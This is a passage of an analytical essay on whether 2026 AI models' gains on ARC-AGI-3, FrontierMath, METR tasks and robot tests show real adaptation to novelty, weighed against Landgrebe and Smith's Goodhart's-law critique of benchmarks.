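At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, so trying everything at random scores very little. The highest score by any model was 0.37% in the first report and 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures.

That spring's failures were roughly what the critics would have expected. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that noticed what an action did but couldn't turn it into a general rule, and models that finished a level without learning how the game worked. Models also mistook a new game for one from their training data. The Dreyfus brothers had worried in 1988 that a network would make this kind of mistake and sort a new case into the wrong type.

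Then the scores rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in early July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in September. A model could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest.

### Forgetting between moves

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

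OpenAI had complained about the standard harness that summer. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing old material with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. (By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester would have scored 48%.)

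In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rejects software made for the test or containing knowledge about it. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University that shows why this distinction matters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness made by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its builders' understanding of the known game, which a better memory would not provide.

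ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats Astra's 62.7% score as the figure for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same harness, and its 99.9% score as a measure of what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Newspapers often compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the fair comparison for Sol's score is Astra's 62.7%, because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 99.9% and the 7.8% come from different tests.

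But the higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember why they made their last move. Someone with Henry Molaison's memory would probably have done badly at these games without being any worse at reasoning. With its memory features on, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public for that comparison, had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure for longer.

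The score counts only actions in the game. Astra's computation between moves was not limited, and the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. So Astra needed less experience of each game than most people do, but made up for it with a great deal of processing. If human flexibility depended on something computation can't supply, Astra shouldn't have been able to substitute processing for experience, at least in these games.

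Other companies' models have since caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also listed 99.95% for GPT-6, so these figures probably come from tests with the companies' own memory features.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step forward but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and always the same response to the same action, which much of life lacks.

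### How new were the games?

The hidden games were new to both Astra and Opus 5, but the developers of both knew what kind of games they would be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles without having any of the real ones, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game. If so, part of the rise from 0.50% came from practice, which is skill rather than intelligence by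 Chollet's definition. We can't tell how large that part was from a single private test of one model, and nobody has published a similar comparison for Astra.

The ARC results also suggest that being good at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't make a model good at another. A model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap in July, although forgetting between moves accounted for some of it.

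### Mathematics and longer work

Hard mathematics also tests how machines cope with novelty. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished research-level problems run by Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Astra's score is on the corrected version. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so it is a weaker test of novelty than the ARC games. Still, these results don't look like those of a machine that lacks some human capacity for mathematics, as Lucas and Penrose argue machines do.

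An unsolved problem is a better test, because its solution can't be in the training data. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. If the proof is right, the model solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1970s.

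Problems like these have answers that somebody can check, which isn't true of most work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the length models can manage used to double every seven months and has lately doubled every four. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had no harder tasks to test them on.

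Wiblin gives several reasons for caution. The tasks are mostly well-specified software work, where a developer can check results automatically and train a model on them. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so trying again helps with only some of the failures. The people in the comparison were also new to the software, and someone who knew it well might take as little as a tenth of the time. That difference matters to an employer, but newcomers are the right comparison for judging how machines cope with what is new to them.

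Messier work is harder to measure. Wiblin describes some attempts to measure it, including vending machine simulators, an "AI Village" that organizes live events, and a real cafe and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He reported in July 2026, two months before Astra's launch, that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. This fits the idea that training works best where success is easy to score.

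### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Landgrebe and Smith think that practical intelligence, which people use without thinking about it, is even further beyond what machines can achieve, because no suitable training data could exist. A fair test of this claim is whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had trained robots on data that included about 100 homes, then had them tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. The robots made many mistakes, but their performance in a new home improved with the number of training homes. With about 100, it was close to that of a version that had also trained in the test homes. So some practical skill carries over to unfamiliar places, and the data for it exists, at least for simple tidying.

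Language models do worse when they have to control a body themselves. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid. Each had five practice runs per task, then faced scenes with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models steered through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The robot managed to put a box on a shelf only by pressing the box between its palms.

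The models' main difficulty here seems to be handling objects rather than coping with new surroundings. If they had been unable to cope with new surroundings, they should have failed in the warehouse too. The software that connects a model to its robot also makes a large difference. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, and in all 10 once it could adjust the speed and send several commands at a time. Even so, on this evidence the best language models of 2026 can't load a dishwasher in a house that is new to them, which most adults can do.

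### The case against benchmarks

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that rising scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which the leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI had announced in February that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

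Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, but tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. If 59.4% of the 138 problems were faulty, about 82 of the 500 were, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might not score much above 84%. The audit shows that the score was unreliable, but not that it was too high.

Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a version that includes private code. The leading models scored about 23% when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older set. They note that some of the drop is due to harder problems. Their other evidence includes a 2024 study by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had trained on the questions. Some companies have also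 entered many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, the best result would be higher than average by luck.

Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this, writing that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark score may correlate with ability until companies start competing for it and find ways to raise it that have little to do with ability.

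They call it a mistake to infer from the faults the audits found in tests that human-level AI is impossible, and they acknowledge that models still make some progress on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that tests with hidden, continually renewed material that developers can't optimize for will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training.

### The prediction against hidden tests

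ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 meet the first of these conditions. The scored puzzles were hidden, and models went from solving almost none of them to nearly all in 14 months on one test and about six months on the other. Memorizing the games cannot explain Astra's results, and the prediction, taken at face value, has failed.

Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that this prediction is already coming true. Reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, but failed on larger versions. This is strange evidence about novelty, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science and its solution is in many textbooks. Ten discs take at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. The models were failing at long calculations,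 which people also do badly without pencil and paper.

A better defence is that ARC Prize hid its games but didn't keep changing their format. Each time it has changed the format, the best models have started near zero and caught up only after companies had months to work on the new one. On this reading, it is the engineers who adapt to what is new, rather than the models. Landgrebe and Smith can add that the games have fixed rules and that mathematics is exact, so both are the kind of system they have always said a computer can model. Running a real cafe or shop is closer to what they mean by an open-ended environment.

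Someone on the other side can answer that the human players who beat ARC-AGI-3 at the first attempt had practised too, through years of experience with objects and, presumably for many of them, video games. If practice on similar games disqualifies a model's score, it would disqualify theirs as well. And if the objection now covers only open-ended situations, it is much narrower than it was, since Dreyfus or Roli and colleagues might well have said that no algorithm could work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game.

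The disagreement would be easier to settle if the critics named a task in advance, said how well an untrained person does at it, and let somebody test the best models on the day it became public. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in March 2026, and the models available then failed. Six months later, nobody has tested Astra on an equally unfamiliar format with the same human comparison.
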